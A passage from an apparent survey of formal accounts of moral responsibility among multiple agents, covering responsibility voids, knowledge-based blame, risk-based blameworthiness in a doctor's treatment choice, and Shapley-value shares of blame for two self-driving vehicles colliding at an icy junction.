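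The proof fails with three agents, and Beach's case soon had three. In December 2014, Montana legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied the petition. Nobody would have been responsible for Beach staying in prison. The board would not have seen to it that he stayed there, because at the start the legislature could have taken away the board's power to keep him in prison. The legislature could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused clemency. The governor would have had no decision to make, because the bill had failed.

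It is hard to see why a failed bill should excuse the board, which would have made the same decision as before. If the legislature had thought the board might deny the petition, avoidance potential, applied to the moves themselves, would make both bodies responsible. Rejecting the bill and denying the petition would together have kept Beach in prison, but neither would have done so alone. Each body could also have acted so that only the governor's refusal could have kept him there.

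Shi deals with the void by asking who is responsible for it. If the legislature had passed the bill, the governor would have been responsible for whatever followed. The legislature could therefore have guaranteed that there was no void, and so could the board by recommending clemency. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. (The Montana House did approve the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.)

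In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov apply the idea to three factories, A, B and C, which act in that order. Each has 20 kilograms of the pollutant, enough on its own to kill the fish.

| First factory to dump | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| C | C, for the death of the fish |
| B | B, for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death |
| A | A, for the fact that nobody is responsible for that void |

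If B is the first to dump, neither B nor C could have guaranteed that the fish lived, because either factory could kill them alone. But if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any death. If A is the first to dump, the same reasoning applies one level higher. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each of *n* agents acts once, in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th level or below. Shi's earlier theorem covers games in which agents can act several times, and its limit depends on the number of possible outcomes. With three factories and eight outcomes, it guarantees only that the search ends by the seventh level.

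Higher-order responsibility makes good sense when someone's job is to assign duties. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a conference reviewer is responsible for failing to review a paper, but if nobody assigned the paper, the committee chair is responsible instead. The idea is less convincing for factory A, because the obvious complaint is that A poisoned the river, not that it made it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Likewise, if a board sends an innocent man to his death, that is worse than leaving nobody to blame.

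### Knowing which option works

Someone facing a locked safe has a strategy that would open it, because one of the combinations works. But if she doesn't know the combination, it would be absurd to blame her for not dialling it. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) therefore requires, for blame, that the agent knew which strategy would prevent the outcome.

In their example, a self-driving truck with failed brakes is approaching a junction. A driver on the other road sees its flashing lights and knows that either accelerating or slowing down would prevent a collision, but she can't tell which because she doesn't know the truck's exact speed. She slows down and they collide, although accelerating would have saved her. She had a strategy that guaranteed safety, but she isn't to blame, because she didn't know what it was. If her car had been self-driving and had received the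 truck's speed by radio, the car would be to blame for slowing down. Formally, the preventing action must work in every situation that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one.

*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) applies this requirement to the killing of a woman named Tatiana by a man named Poddar. Her parents could have prevented her death, but they lacked crucial information and didn't know how. The university knew what the parents could have done. Poddar is to blame because he knew how he could have prevented the killing.

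Because the requirement is all or nothing, if the driver had strong evidence that accelerating would work but couldn't be sure, she would be blameless even if she slowed down. Avoidance potential could instead treat the truck's speed as another uncertainty, which would make her responsible for choosing the option with the worse odds. This difference matters especially for harms that no strategy can rule out.

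Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, separate what agents could have done from what they knew. They start with groups and define three forms of responsibility, each of which applies to the smallest groups that meet its condition:

| Form | What the group must have been able to do | The two friends who missed each other |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | avoid the outcome, given what everyone else planned | each friend alone |
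| Strategic | guarantee avoiding it at some point in the actual course of events, given what the group knew | only the pair |
| Forward | guarantee avoiding it from the start | only the pair |

In one example, ten marksmen face a prisoner. Exactly one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the men knows which. If the prisoner dies, the man with the live bullet bears all the causal responsibility, since the death would not have happened if he had not fired. But no marksman knew whether his own choice mattered, and only all ten together could have guaranteed that the prisoner lived. Strategic responsibility therefore belongs to the whole squad, and each man's share is a tenth.

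Knowledge can also concentrate responsibility on one person. Three victims of a car accident need first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and one victim dies. Only the fourth bystander is strategically responsible, because the second could hope that later bystanders would help, while the fourth knew that nobody else was coming.

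Baier and colleagues calculate individual shares with the Shapley value, which is the average difference a member makes by joining a group, taken over every possible order of joining. They point out that voids hardly ever arise on their account, because everyone acting together can usually avoid the outcome. Only the board and the governor together could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so when the board refuses clemency, each bears half of the strategic responsibility. This is odd, because the governor never had a decision to make. The board bears all the causal responsibility if the governor would have granted clemency, but each bears half if he would have refused.

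### Procedures that always leave someone responsible

Under guaranteed prevention, the only procedures without voids are those that Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, call elected dictatorships. In these procedures, some agent always reaches a point where they can impose either a yes or a no, though which agent it is can depend on how the procedure unfolds.

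In one example, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none is ever responsible. The dean could have decided the question either way, so she is responsible for the result even if the committee decides it. Under this condition, deans would not avoid blame for unpopular decisions by delegating them.

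To launch American Minuteman II missiles, the president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. This procedure is not an elected dictatorship. If the missiles fly, all three people are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If the country is under nuclear attack and the president fails to order a retaliatory strike, nobody is responsible for the lack of one, because no one could have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

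The proof that a procedure without voids must be an elected dictatorship is fairly simple when everyone knows all the earlier moves. If there are no voids, somebody must at some point be able to force one of the answers. Suppose Ana is the first person who can, and she can force a yes but not a no. If she plays to force a yes, nobody else can force a no from then on, and the others can act so that she never becomes able to force one herself. The answer is then yes, and nobody could have guaranteed a no at any point, so there is a void. So in a procedure without voids, the first person able to force one answer must also be able to force the other at that moment.

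The clemency procedure is an elected dictatorship only if the board supports the petition, because the governor can then grant or deny clemency. A board that refuses the petition guarantees the prisoner's death, but it could not have guaranteed his survival by supporting it, because the governor could still have denied clemency.

The theorem requires a yes-or-no decision. If "maybe" is also possible, an agent might be able to block any one of the three answers without being able to impose any of them. That agent is responsible for whichever answer results, so there is no responsibility void even though there is no dictator.

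Diffusion is nearly as hard to avoid. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, consider procedures in which agents move in turn and know all the earlier moves. With two agents, a procedure avoids diffusion only if one of them is a dictator from the start. With more agents, any procedure that avoids diffusion is an elected dictatorship.

Their main example is the passage of a US law, with Congress treated as one agent. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden him. The earlier Articles of Confederation avoided this diffusion by having no president, which left Congress in sole control. Voting by secret ballot is outside the theorem because the voters act at the same time. A majority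 vote can avoid diffusion without a dictator, but when no single voter can guarantee a result, nobody is responsible.

These theorems depend on guaranteed prevention. Under Duijf and Van De Putte's weaker condition, some majority procedures have neither voids nor a dictator. Naumov and Tao similarly conclude from their own result that avoiding voids without a dictator requires considering other forms of responsibility.

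### Checking a real procedure for voids

The clemency table has four cells, so anyone can check it by hand. With 20 officials who each say yes or no, the table would need over a million cells, and with 50, more than a quadrillion. A rulebook can describe the same procedure in a few lines. Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to find voids and diffusion given only such a description, written as a logical formula, when each agent acts once in a fixed order.

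Showing that there are no voids means showing that for every way the procedure can go wrong, some official had an option that would have prevented it whatever the later officials did. This has the pattern "for every … there is … such that for every …", which computer scientists label Π3. Showing that there is no diffusion has the shorter pattern "for every … there is …", labelled Π2. Jiang and Naumov prove that the two problems are complete for these classes, so each is as hard as any problem with the same pattern. Checking for both faults together is only Π2-complete, and so easier in this sense than checking for voids alone.

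Higher-order responsibility voids are even harder to check for. Deciding whether there is always someone responsible at level *d* or below is Π2*d*+1-complete, so each further level adds two quantifier alternations.

No method can quickly check every procedure from its rules unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect. This is consistent with the fast methods for checking responsibility in a game given by Shi and by Baier and colleagues. Their methods start from the complete tree of possible moves, which is far too big to write down for a long procedure.

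These results concern the worst case. A hiring committee or a clemency board has few enough stages to check completely, and some large procedures have a structure that shows whether a void is possible without a full check. For example, if the last official knows every earlier decision and can always choose either result, there can be no void, however complicated the earlier stages are. Someone designing a long procedure would do better to build in a feature like this than to write the rules first and look for voids later.

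## A doctor and three treatments: responsibility when risk can only be reduced

Doctors often know only the odds of what their decisions will do, unlike a board that knows what refusing clemency will do to a prisoner. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical adviser, whom we can take to be a doctor, with a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. She can prescribe treatment A, B or C, which would lower that chance to 55%, 30% or 10% respectively.

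No treatment guarantees the patient's survival, so under guaranteed prevention the doctor is not responsible for his death if she prescribes A, or even if she prescribes nothing. Most people would disagree, because C was available and would have made his death far less likely.

### The safest option, or no added risk

Gladyshev and colleagues propose two conditions to replace guaranteed prevention. Under the first, agents are responsible for a harm if they knew of an option that would have made it less likely. The doctor can avoid responsibility under this condition only by prescribing C.

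This condition looks too strict in the second example. A self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident if it maintains its speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and zero if it stops at a parking lot. A car that always took the safest option would stop and never set off again. Guaranteed prevention has a similar flaw here, because under it the car is responsible for any accident it has at a steady speed, since stopping would have ruled one out.

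Under the second condition, agents are responsible only if they raised the risk above its starting level and could have avoided doing so. The car may then keep its speed but not increase it.

| Choice | Risk of harm | Responsible under guaranteed prevention, if the harm occurs | Responsible for not taking the safest option | Responsible for increasing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 60% | no | yes | no |
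| Treatment A | 55% | no | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | no | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no | no |
| Car stops | 0% | no harm possible | no | no |
| Car maintains speed | 0.001% | yes | yes | no |
| Car speeds up | 0.005% | yes | yes | yes |

The second condition works in the highway example but not in the doctor example, where it implies that a doctor who prescribes A when C is available isn't responsible. The result also depends heavily on the patient's initial risk. If the patient were already taking C and the doctor switched him to A, she would have raised his risk from 10% to 55% and would be responsible, even though the drug, the risk and the better alternative are the same in both cases. Gladyshev and colleagues don't choose between the two conditions, because they think different conditions suit different settings.

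In earlier work, they used a fixed threshold. Agents were responsible if they left the risk above the threshold when they could have brought it down to that level or lower. With a threshold of 20%, the doctor is responsible if she prescribes A or B. Lowering the threshold to 5% makes the standard stricter, but it excuses her whatever she prescribes, because no treatment brings the risk that low. Gladyshev and colleagues instead object that laws against endangering people don't usually specify a probability.

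A variant with a margin of tolerance, which they mention only briefly, works better. Under it, agents are responsible if their choice was riskier than a safer option by at least some set amount. With a margin of 0.002 percentage points, the car may maintain its speed but not increase it, and the doctor must still prescribe C. This condition gives the intuitive verdict in both examples and needs no starting level, though somebody has to set the margin. The obvious reason to allow the car a small risk is that stopping would defeat the purpose of the journey, but none of these conditions depends on what the agent would give up by choosing a safer option.

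### What the safer choice would cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost in their degree of blameworthiness. To compare the agent's choice *a* with an alternative *a′*, they calculate:

δ × (N − k) / N

Here δ is the amount by which *a′* would have lowered the probability of the harm, or 0 if it would not have. *k* is the extra cost of *a′* over *a*, or 0 if *a′* costs no more. The modeller chooses *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any option, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result over all the alternatives.

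If all the doctor's options cost the same, her blameworthiness is simply the gap between her choice and C. It is 0.45 for A and 0.20 for B. Now suppose that C requires a night of exhausting surgery, which costs her 60 units, that B costs her 10, and that A and no treatment cost her nothing. With *N* at 100, the results are:

| Doctor's choice | Compared with B | Compared with C | Blameworthiness | Blameworthiness without costs |
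|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Treatment A | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Treatment C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The costs halve her blameworthiness for prescribing A and change the reason for it. Without costs, she is at fault for not prescribing C, but with them she is at fault mainly for not prescribing at least B. If *N* were 1,000, her blameworthiness for A would be 0.423 and the comparison with C would again decide it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight of cost is somewhat subjective.

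Braham and van Hees deal with cost through eligibility, so an alternative either counts in full or doesn't count at all. A sliding scale seems more natural for the herder who would have had to give up 4 of her 9 coins, but less natural when the cost is extreme. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by sacrificing his own life. If *N* is just above the cost of dying, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death is close to 0, but it can't be exactly 0 because *N* must exceed every cost. Braham and van Hees would excuse him entirely, as they excuse the carjacked driver.

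The cost also depends on the agent's preferences. A doctor who dislikes her patient may find spending a night saving him a greater emotional burden, but that shouldn't reduce her blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of which costs to include partly to the modeller, so applying their formula requires a prior moral judgement, just as eligibility does.

They are careful about which probabilities to use. If a lazy doctor believes a drug is safe because he never read the warnings about patients with heart conditions, they would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned had he read those warnings. Gladyshev and colleagues' conditions would excuse him, because they require the agent to have known that another option was safer. The older account seems better here, because his ignorance was his own fault.

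The formula also gives a separate value for each harm. In another of their examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. Leaving costs aside, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the agent's choice with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects. A doctor who prescribes C deserves praise for the patient's survival if the default is no treatment, but not if C is the standard treatment. The agent must also have intended the good result, and a higher cost increases the praise. (The formula they print for this can exceed 1, which they meant to rule out. Counting only the extra cost as a share of the maximum would fix it.)

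### Risk without harm

A patient who receives treatment A has a 45% chance of surviving. On most formal accounts, a doctor whose patient survives isn't responsible for anything, because the harm never happened. Gladyshev and colleagues disagree and hold her responsible for the risk itself. They point out that the law already punishes people for some risks, such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it.

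Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure also does not depend on the outcome, so the doctor's blameworthiness for prescribing A is 0.45 whether the patient lives or dies. They treat causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, and cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggesting that ordinary people also make this distinction. People judge how wrong an action was mainly by what the agent believed and intended, but they also consider what the action caused when they decide on punishment.

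On Braham and van Hees's account, a doctor can be to blame even if the patient survives. Nobody can be a cause of a death that didn't happen, but we can choose a different state of affairs, that the patient faced a risk of more than 10%. Prescribing A guarantees this, so it has an avoidance potential of 0, while prescribing C has an avoidance potential of 1. A doctor who prescribes A is therefore responsible for exposing the patient to an unnecessary risk. A critic could reply that a risk does no harm to someone who survives and never learns of it, but the patient would still have a reasonable complaint if he found out.

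### Causing the death, or making it likely

If the patient dies, we can also ask whether the doctor is responsible for his death. Since Braham and van Hees's agents are unsure only of what other agents will do, applying avoidance potential to the doctor means treating the patient's condition as the move of another player, whom game theorists usually call nature. Suppose that each treatment saves everyone whom a weaker one would have saved. There are then five kinds of patient, and the doctor can't tell which kind she is treating:

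| Kind of patient | Share | No treatment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives anyway | 40% | lives | lives | lives | lives |
| Needs A or stronger | 5% | dies, doctor is a cause | lives | lives | lives |
| Needs B or stronger | 25% | dies, doctor is a cause | dies, doctor is a cause | lives | lives |
| Needs C | 20% | dies, doctor is a cause | dies, doctor is a cause | dies, doctor is a cause | lives |
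| Beyond help | 10% | dies | dies | dies | dies |
| Chance of death | | 60% | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Avoidance potential | | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 |

Under the NESS test, the doctor is not a cause of the patient's death if he is beyond help, because his condition is then sufficient for his death whatever she prescribes. If he dies but was not beyond help, his condition is sufficient only together with her choice, so she is a cause. Her chance of causing his death is therefore 10 percentage points below his chance of dying whichever option she takes, so the two accounts rank her options in the same order.

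They differ about what she is responsible for afterwards. If a patient dies after receiving A, there is an 82% chance (45 out of 55) that B or C would have saved him. Braham and van Hees would hold her responsible for his death only if B or C would in fact have saved him, and often nobody can find out whether either would have.

The gap between the accounts widens when other people contribute to the harm. Suppose one of the four herders thinks that each of the others is 90% likely to graze three cows, independently of the rest. If she holds back, she saves the pasture only if exactly two others graze three cows, which has a probability of 0.243. Leaving costs aside, that is her blameworthiness for grazing three cows. But if she grazes three, she is a cause of the collapse whenever at least two others do the same, which has a probability of 0.972. As she becomes more certain that the others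 will overgraze, the first probability falls towards 0 and the second rises towards 1.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case about overfishing. They find it "somewhat disconcerting" that each fisherman might bear much less than an equal share of the blame because he rightly expected the others to overfish. They suggest first blaming the fishermen as a group, who together could have saved the fish, and then dividing that blame among them.

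The two accounts agree on which option is better in both of these examples, but they disagree in the case of the bomb with two switches and three detonators. The second assassin raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 by turning his switch on, but lowered his chance of causing it from 0.6 to 0.4. Beckers resolves the conflict by putting the chance of the harm first and using the chance of causing it only to break ties. For an agent who is responsible, this combined rule also gives a degree of responsibility. It adds how much his choice raised the probability of the harm to α times how much it raised the probability of his causing it, where α is a weight that the modeller chooses. Both amounts compare his choice with the best option under the combined rule, and the second can't fall below 0.

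| Agent | Rise in the chance of harm | Rise in the chance of causing it | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second assassin, who turned his switch on | 0.4 | none | 0.4 |
| Sniper who was certain the other would shoot | 0 | 1 | α |
| Sniper who thought the other 10% likely to shoot | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 + α |
| Doctor who caused a death by prescribing A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.45α |

So a sniper with an unreliable partner is more responsible than one with a reliable partner, because he had more reason to think that the victim's life depended on him. Beckers reports that people in experiments judge such cases the same way. Because of the term α, a sniper with a perfectly reliable partner still bears some responsibility, whereas on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure he bears no blame for the death.

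One weakness of the combined rule is that its tie-breaker matters only in an exact tie. Suppose a soldier at an execution has a 95% chance of killing the prisoner, and another soldier will take his place if he refuses. Under the rule, if the replacement is exactly as accurate, the first soldier is responsible for the death when he shoots and kills. If the replacement has a 96% chance, the first soldier is not responsible, because shooting made the prisoner's death slightly less likely. One percentage point seems too small a difference to decide whether he is responsible.

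### Causes that work through other events

Beckers's objection that game forms leave out intermediate events also applies to cases other than the faster sniper. In one, which Beckers adapts from Halpern and Judea Pearl, three people want a prisoner dead. Abe loads Ben's gun, but Ben doesn't shoot. Cal, who has his own gun and planned to shoot only if Ben didn't, then kills the prisoner.

Abe did not cause the death, since nobody fired the gun he loaded. But if we list Cal's plan as a strategy, Abe counts as a cause under the NESS test. His loading the gun and Cal's plan together guarantee the death, because either Ben fires a loaded gun or Cal shoots. Cal's plan alone does not, because Ben might have pulled the trigger of an empty gun, and Cal would then not have shot. Beckers uses the case against Halpern's definition of causation, under which Abe is also a cause.

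Braham and van Hees can avoid this result by applying the test only to the moves people actually made. Cal's shot alone was sufficient, so Abe no longer counts as a cause. Beckers concedes that games showing the order of moves might be able to represent indirect causes. The objection therefore counts more against tables of strategies, which Braham and van Hees mostly use, than against game theory.

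Tracing the links between events can produce mistakes of its own, because a sniper's failure to fire can then count as a cause of a death. Suppose a sniper wrongly believes that he is holding a flare gun and that firing it would make the victim duck. He doesn't fire, and a second sniper kills the victim. The first sniper would count as responsible for the death because he believed that firing would have made him less likely to cause it, even though firing would have killed the victim. Beckers's extra condition on causes rules out this result. We can still criticise the sniper for not trying to save the victim, just as we can criticise Bob for not trying to phone the police.

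### Seven conditions that often reduce to three

Both sides of this dispute rely on two ideas, causing something and making it more or less likely. These ideas can be combined in several ways, and Beckers refers to work by Hein Duijf that sets out the possible conditions and how they are related. Seven of them are simple enough to apply to the doctor:

| Condition for responsibility | Choices that meet it |
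|---|---|
| 1. She caused the death | no treatment, A or B, if a stronger treatment would have saved the patient |
| 2. No other option would have made the death more likely | no treatment |
| 3. Another option would have made the death less likely | no treatment, A or B |
| 4. Another option would have made her less likely to cause the death | no treatment, A or B |
| 5. No other option would have made her more likely to cause the death | no treatment |
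| 6. Another option would have made her more likely to cause his survival | no treatment, A or B |
| 7. No other option would have made her less likely to cause his survival | no treatment |

Braham and van Hees require conditions 1 and 4. Beckers requires condition 1 together with condition 3, or with condition 4 if there is a tie. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is above 0 exactly when condition 3 holds. If the doctor knows the risks, Gladyshev and colleagues' condition about the safest option is also met exactly when condition 3 holds. Their condition about increasing the risk is not in the table, because it compares the doctor's choice with a starting level of risk instead of with her other options.

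In the doctor's case, the seven conditions reduce to three. Conditions 3, 4 and 6 all pick out the same choices. Conditions 2, 5 and 7 also match one another, and under them she would be to blame only for the worst choice she could make. Condition 1 remains separate because it depends on what happened to the patient.

The same reduction occurs whenever an agent faces only one other player, if she gives each of that player's options some chance and doesn't think her own choice affects the other player's. With more players, it occurs under the same assumptions if her options can be ranked, so that of any two, one is at least as good as the other at avoiding the harm whatever the others do. The herders' options can be ranked this way, because grazing fewer cows can never cause a collapse that grazing more would have prevented. The reduction also occurs when agents have no probabilities and must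 compare their options case by case, as the members of Duijf and Van De Putte's committees do.

This explains why Beckers needed detonators to make the two accounts recommend opposite choices. If each assassin is unsure what the other will do, a game form with two assassins and two switches can't produce such a conflict. Adding a third switch makes the conflict possible, because whether it is safer for an assassin to turn on their own switch may then depend on how the other two are set.

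It also explains why certainty matters so much in the case of the two snipers. If sniper 1 is sure that sniper 2 will shoot, holding his fire can't make the death any less likely, and he had a better option on only one of the two accounts. If he thinks there is even a 1% chance that sniper 2 will hold fire, he had a better option on both. How much better still depends on the account, because holding his fire would have lowered the probability of the death by only 0.01, but would have lowered the probability of his causing it from 1 to 0.

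## Two vehicles at an icy junction: dividing responsibility by what each could have done

After a crash, an insurer or a court may have to decide how much responsibility to assign to each driver. Avoidance potential doesn't determine these shares, because it compares one agent's options with each other, and different agents' scores needn't add up to a fixed total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility and illustrates it with two self-driving vehicles.

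In snowy weather, one vehicle is heading west and the other north towards a junction without signals. Each can brake or not. Both want to save time, so neither brakes, and they crash. Braking might not have worked anyway. The westbound vehicle would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the northbound one with probability 0.6. They crash only if neither stops, so the probability of a crash is:

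| | Northbound brakes | Northbound does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound brakes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Westbound does not brake | 0.6 | 1 |

Avoidance potential doesn't distinguish the two vehicles. If we treat the ice as another player, the two failures to brake together guarantee a crash whatever the ice is like, but neither failure guarantees one alone, so both are causes by the NESS test. If each vehicle was certain that the other wouldn't brake, not braking scored 0 and braking scored 1 for both. Both vehicles are therefore responsible. But if they had braked, the westbound vehicle would probably have stopped and the northbound one probably wouldn't have, which seems relevant to how much responsibility each should bear.

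### Averaging over the order of joining

Mu and Najib divide responsibility with the Shapley value, as Baier and colleagues do. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing out what a group earns together, and it gives each member the average amount they add by joining, over all possible orders of joining. For agent *i* among *n* agents, the formula is:

share of *i* = Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J with *i*) − v(J) ], summed over all groups J that exclude *i*

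Here |J| is the size of the group and v(J) is its value. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J come before *i*.

At the junction, v(J) is the probability of a crash if the vehicles in J do what they actually did and any others do whatever makes a crash least likely. With no vehicles in the group, both brake and the value is 0.12. With only the westbound vehicle in it, the value is 0.6, and with only the northbound vehicle, 0.2. With both, it is 1. There are two orders of joining:

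| Order | Westbound vehicle adds | Northbound vehicle adds |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Northbound first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Both orders start at 0.12 and end at 1, so the shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that both vehicles would have slid into the junction even if both had braked. Nothing they could have done at that point would have removed that risk, so neither is responsible for it. If both had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would have been 0.

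We can get the same numbers by asking what the ice would have allowed:

| Which vehicles could have stopped | Probability | Westbound's part | Northbound's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the westbound | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Only the northbound | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Either | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

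Each share is thus an average over possibilities that nobody could tell apart beforehand. If tests on the road later showed that the northbound vehicle could not have stopped, its share would fall to 0 and the westbound vehicle's would rise to 0.8.

### What would the other vehicle have done?

The calculation uses an assumption that is false of the actual crash. When the westbound vehicle joins first, its 0.48 depends on the northbound vehicle braking, which it didn't do. If we instead hold the northbound vehicle to what it did, braking by the westbound vehicle would have cut the risk from 1 to 0.2, a difference of 0.8. The three ways of counting answer different questions:

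| Assumption about the other vehicle | Westbound | Northbound | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does what it did | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | How much would it have helped if this vehicle alone had braked? |
| It does its best | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 | How much risk would this vehicle have added if the other had braked? |
| Average of the two | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 | How should the two divide the risk they could have avoided? |

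The first row suits judging a vehicle's decision if it knew that the other wouldn't brake. But that row double-counts the 0.32 chance that either vehicle could have stopped, and the second row leaves it out. An insurer splitting a bill needs the third row, which would assign about 73% of the bill to the westbound vehicle's owner.

The case of the two snipers is another reason not to rely on the first row. That row would score both men 0, because neither shot made a difference given the other. The Shapley value gives each of them a half, because whoever joins first raises the probability of death from 0 to 1.

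However, assuming that outsiders do their best also means assuming that they know what the group does. This makes no difference at the junction, where braking reduces the risk whatever the other vehicle does, but it matters for the two friends who forgot to say where they would meet. If you go to the station, the formula assumes that your friend, doing their best, goes there too. Each friend then gets half the responsibility for the missed meeting, although neither could have known where to go. The method leaves no void whenever the agents together could have made the harm less likely, but in this case only because it ignores what they didn't know.

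Mu and Najib also state that an agent's share can't fall when we describe the outcome more broadly, provided the broader outcome was avoidable. The junction gives a counterexample. Suppose the broader outcome is that the westbound vehicle doesn't get straight through, either because it crashes or because it stops. Not braking was its best way of getting through, whatever the northbound vehicle did, so its share of responsibility for this outcome is 0. The northbound vehicle's share is 0.4. The westbound vehicle is responsible for the crash but not for failing to get through. This is a drawback only if we expect responsibility to behave like a quantity of damage. On Braham and van Hees's account too, a person can be responsible for one feature of an outcome and not for another.

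### Better brakes, more responsibility

The westbound vehicle gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib think this is reasonable. If the northbound vehicle could have stopped for certain, they would assign it more of the responsibility, since it could have ruled out the crash on its own. Their formula agrees:

| Northbound vehicle's chance of failing to stop | Westbound's share | Northbound's share |
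|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Perfect brakes would more than double the northbound vehicle's share, and would reduce the westbound vehicle's share even though that vehicle had not changed. A northbound vehicle with no working brakes would bear no responsibility. An owner who let the tyres wear out could use the same reasoning as a defence.

One reply is that better brakes increase a vehicle's share of responsibility only if it doesn't use them. If the northbound vehicle had perfect brakes and used them, there would be no crash. Its extra responsibility is therefore for failing to use the brakes rather than for having them. That seems fair if the vehicle chose not to brake in order to save time. It seems less fair if the same sensor fault kept both vehicles from braking, since the one with better brakes would still get more of the blame for an identical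 lapse.

The worn tyres need a different reply. We can start the game earlier, as with the ambulance driver who took methamphetamine. Suppose the northbound vehicle could have had tyres as good as the westbound one's, and the game form includes this choice. The risk with best conduct is then 0.04, and each vehicle's share is 0.48. Worn tyres no longer reduce the northbound vehicle's share, because having them now counts as one of its choices. As before, someone has to decide which earlier choices to include.

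Mu and Najib also want each vehicle to factor its share of responsibility into its decisions by subtracting that share, multiplied by a weight, from its other payoffs. In their example, the weight is 10, and they find an equilibrium in which the westbound vehicle brakes 42% of the time and the northbound one 62.5%. But the formula they use there makes a crash impossible if neither vehicle brakes, which contradicts their earlier figures. With the earlier figures, the westbound vehicle always brakes, since braking has a higher payoff for it anyway, and the northbound one never does. Not braking gains the northbound vehicle 1.92, while its share is only 0.08, so it would brake only if the weight exceeded 24. The share of 0.08 is exactly the risk it adds when the other vehicle brakes (0.2 − 0.12), so the low penalty isn't a mistake in the measure. Whether the penalty deters depends on the weight,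 which the theory doesn't specify.

### Counting the options that one vehicle takes from another

Mu and Najib's method requires the probability of a crash under every combination of choices. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, avoid probabilities and count safe moves instead. To measure one agent's effect on another, they compare the safe moves the second agent has with those it would have had if the first had made its expected move:

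score = (safe moves if the first agent had made its expected move − safe moves it actually left) / (safe moves if the first agent had made its expected move)

A score of 1 means that the first agent left the second no safe move, and a negative score means that it gave the second more room than expected. The expected moves, called *moves de rigueur*, must be such that nobody collides if everyone makes them.

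The tests of the measure use a grid world, where each agent can stay put or move one to four squares in any of four directions. In one test, two cars in a lane each move one square towards the other and collide. The expected move is to stay put. If the left-hand car had stayed, the right-hand car would have had six safe moves instead of five, so the left-hand car scores 1/6, or about 0.17. The right-hand car cut the left-hand car's safe moves from four to three, so it scores 1/4, or 0.25. Its score is higher because the left-hand car had fewer safe moves to begin with.

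Changing the expected move can reverse a verdict. Suppose both cars should have moved two squares to the right, as on a road where nobody may stop. The left-hand car's move of one square to the right, which earlier counted as taking options away, now counts as making room. It scores −0.25 because it left the other car five safe moves, while the expected move would have left four.

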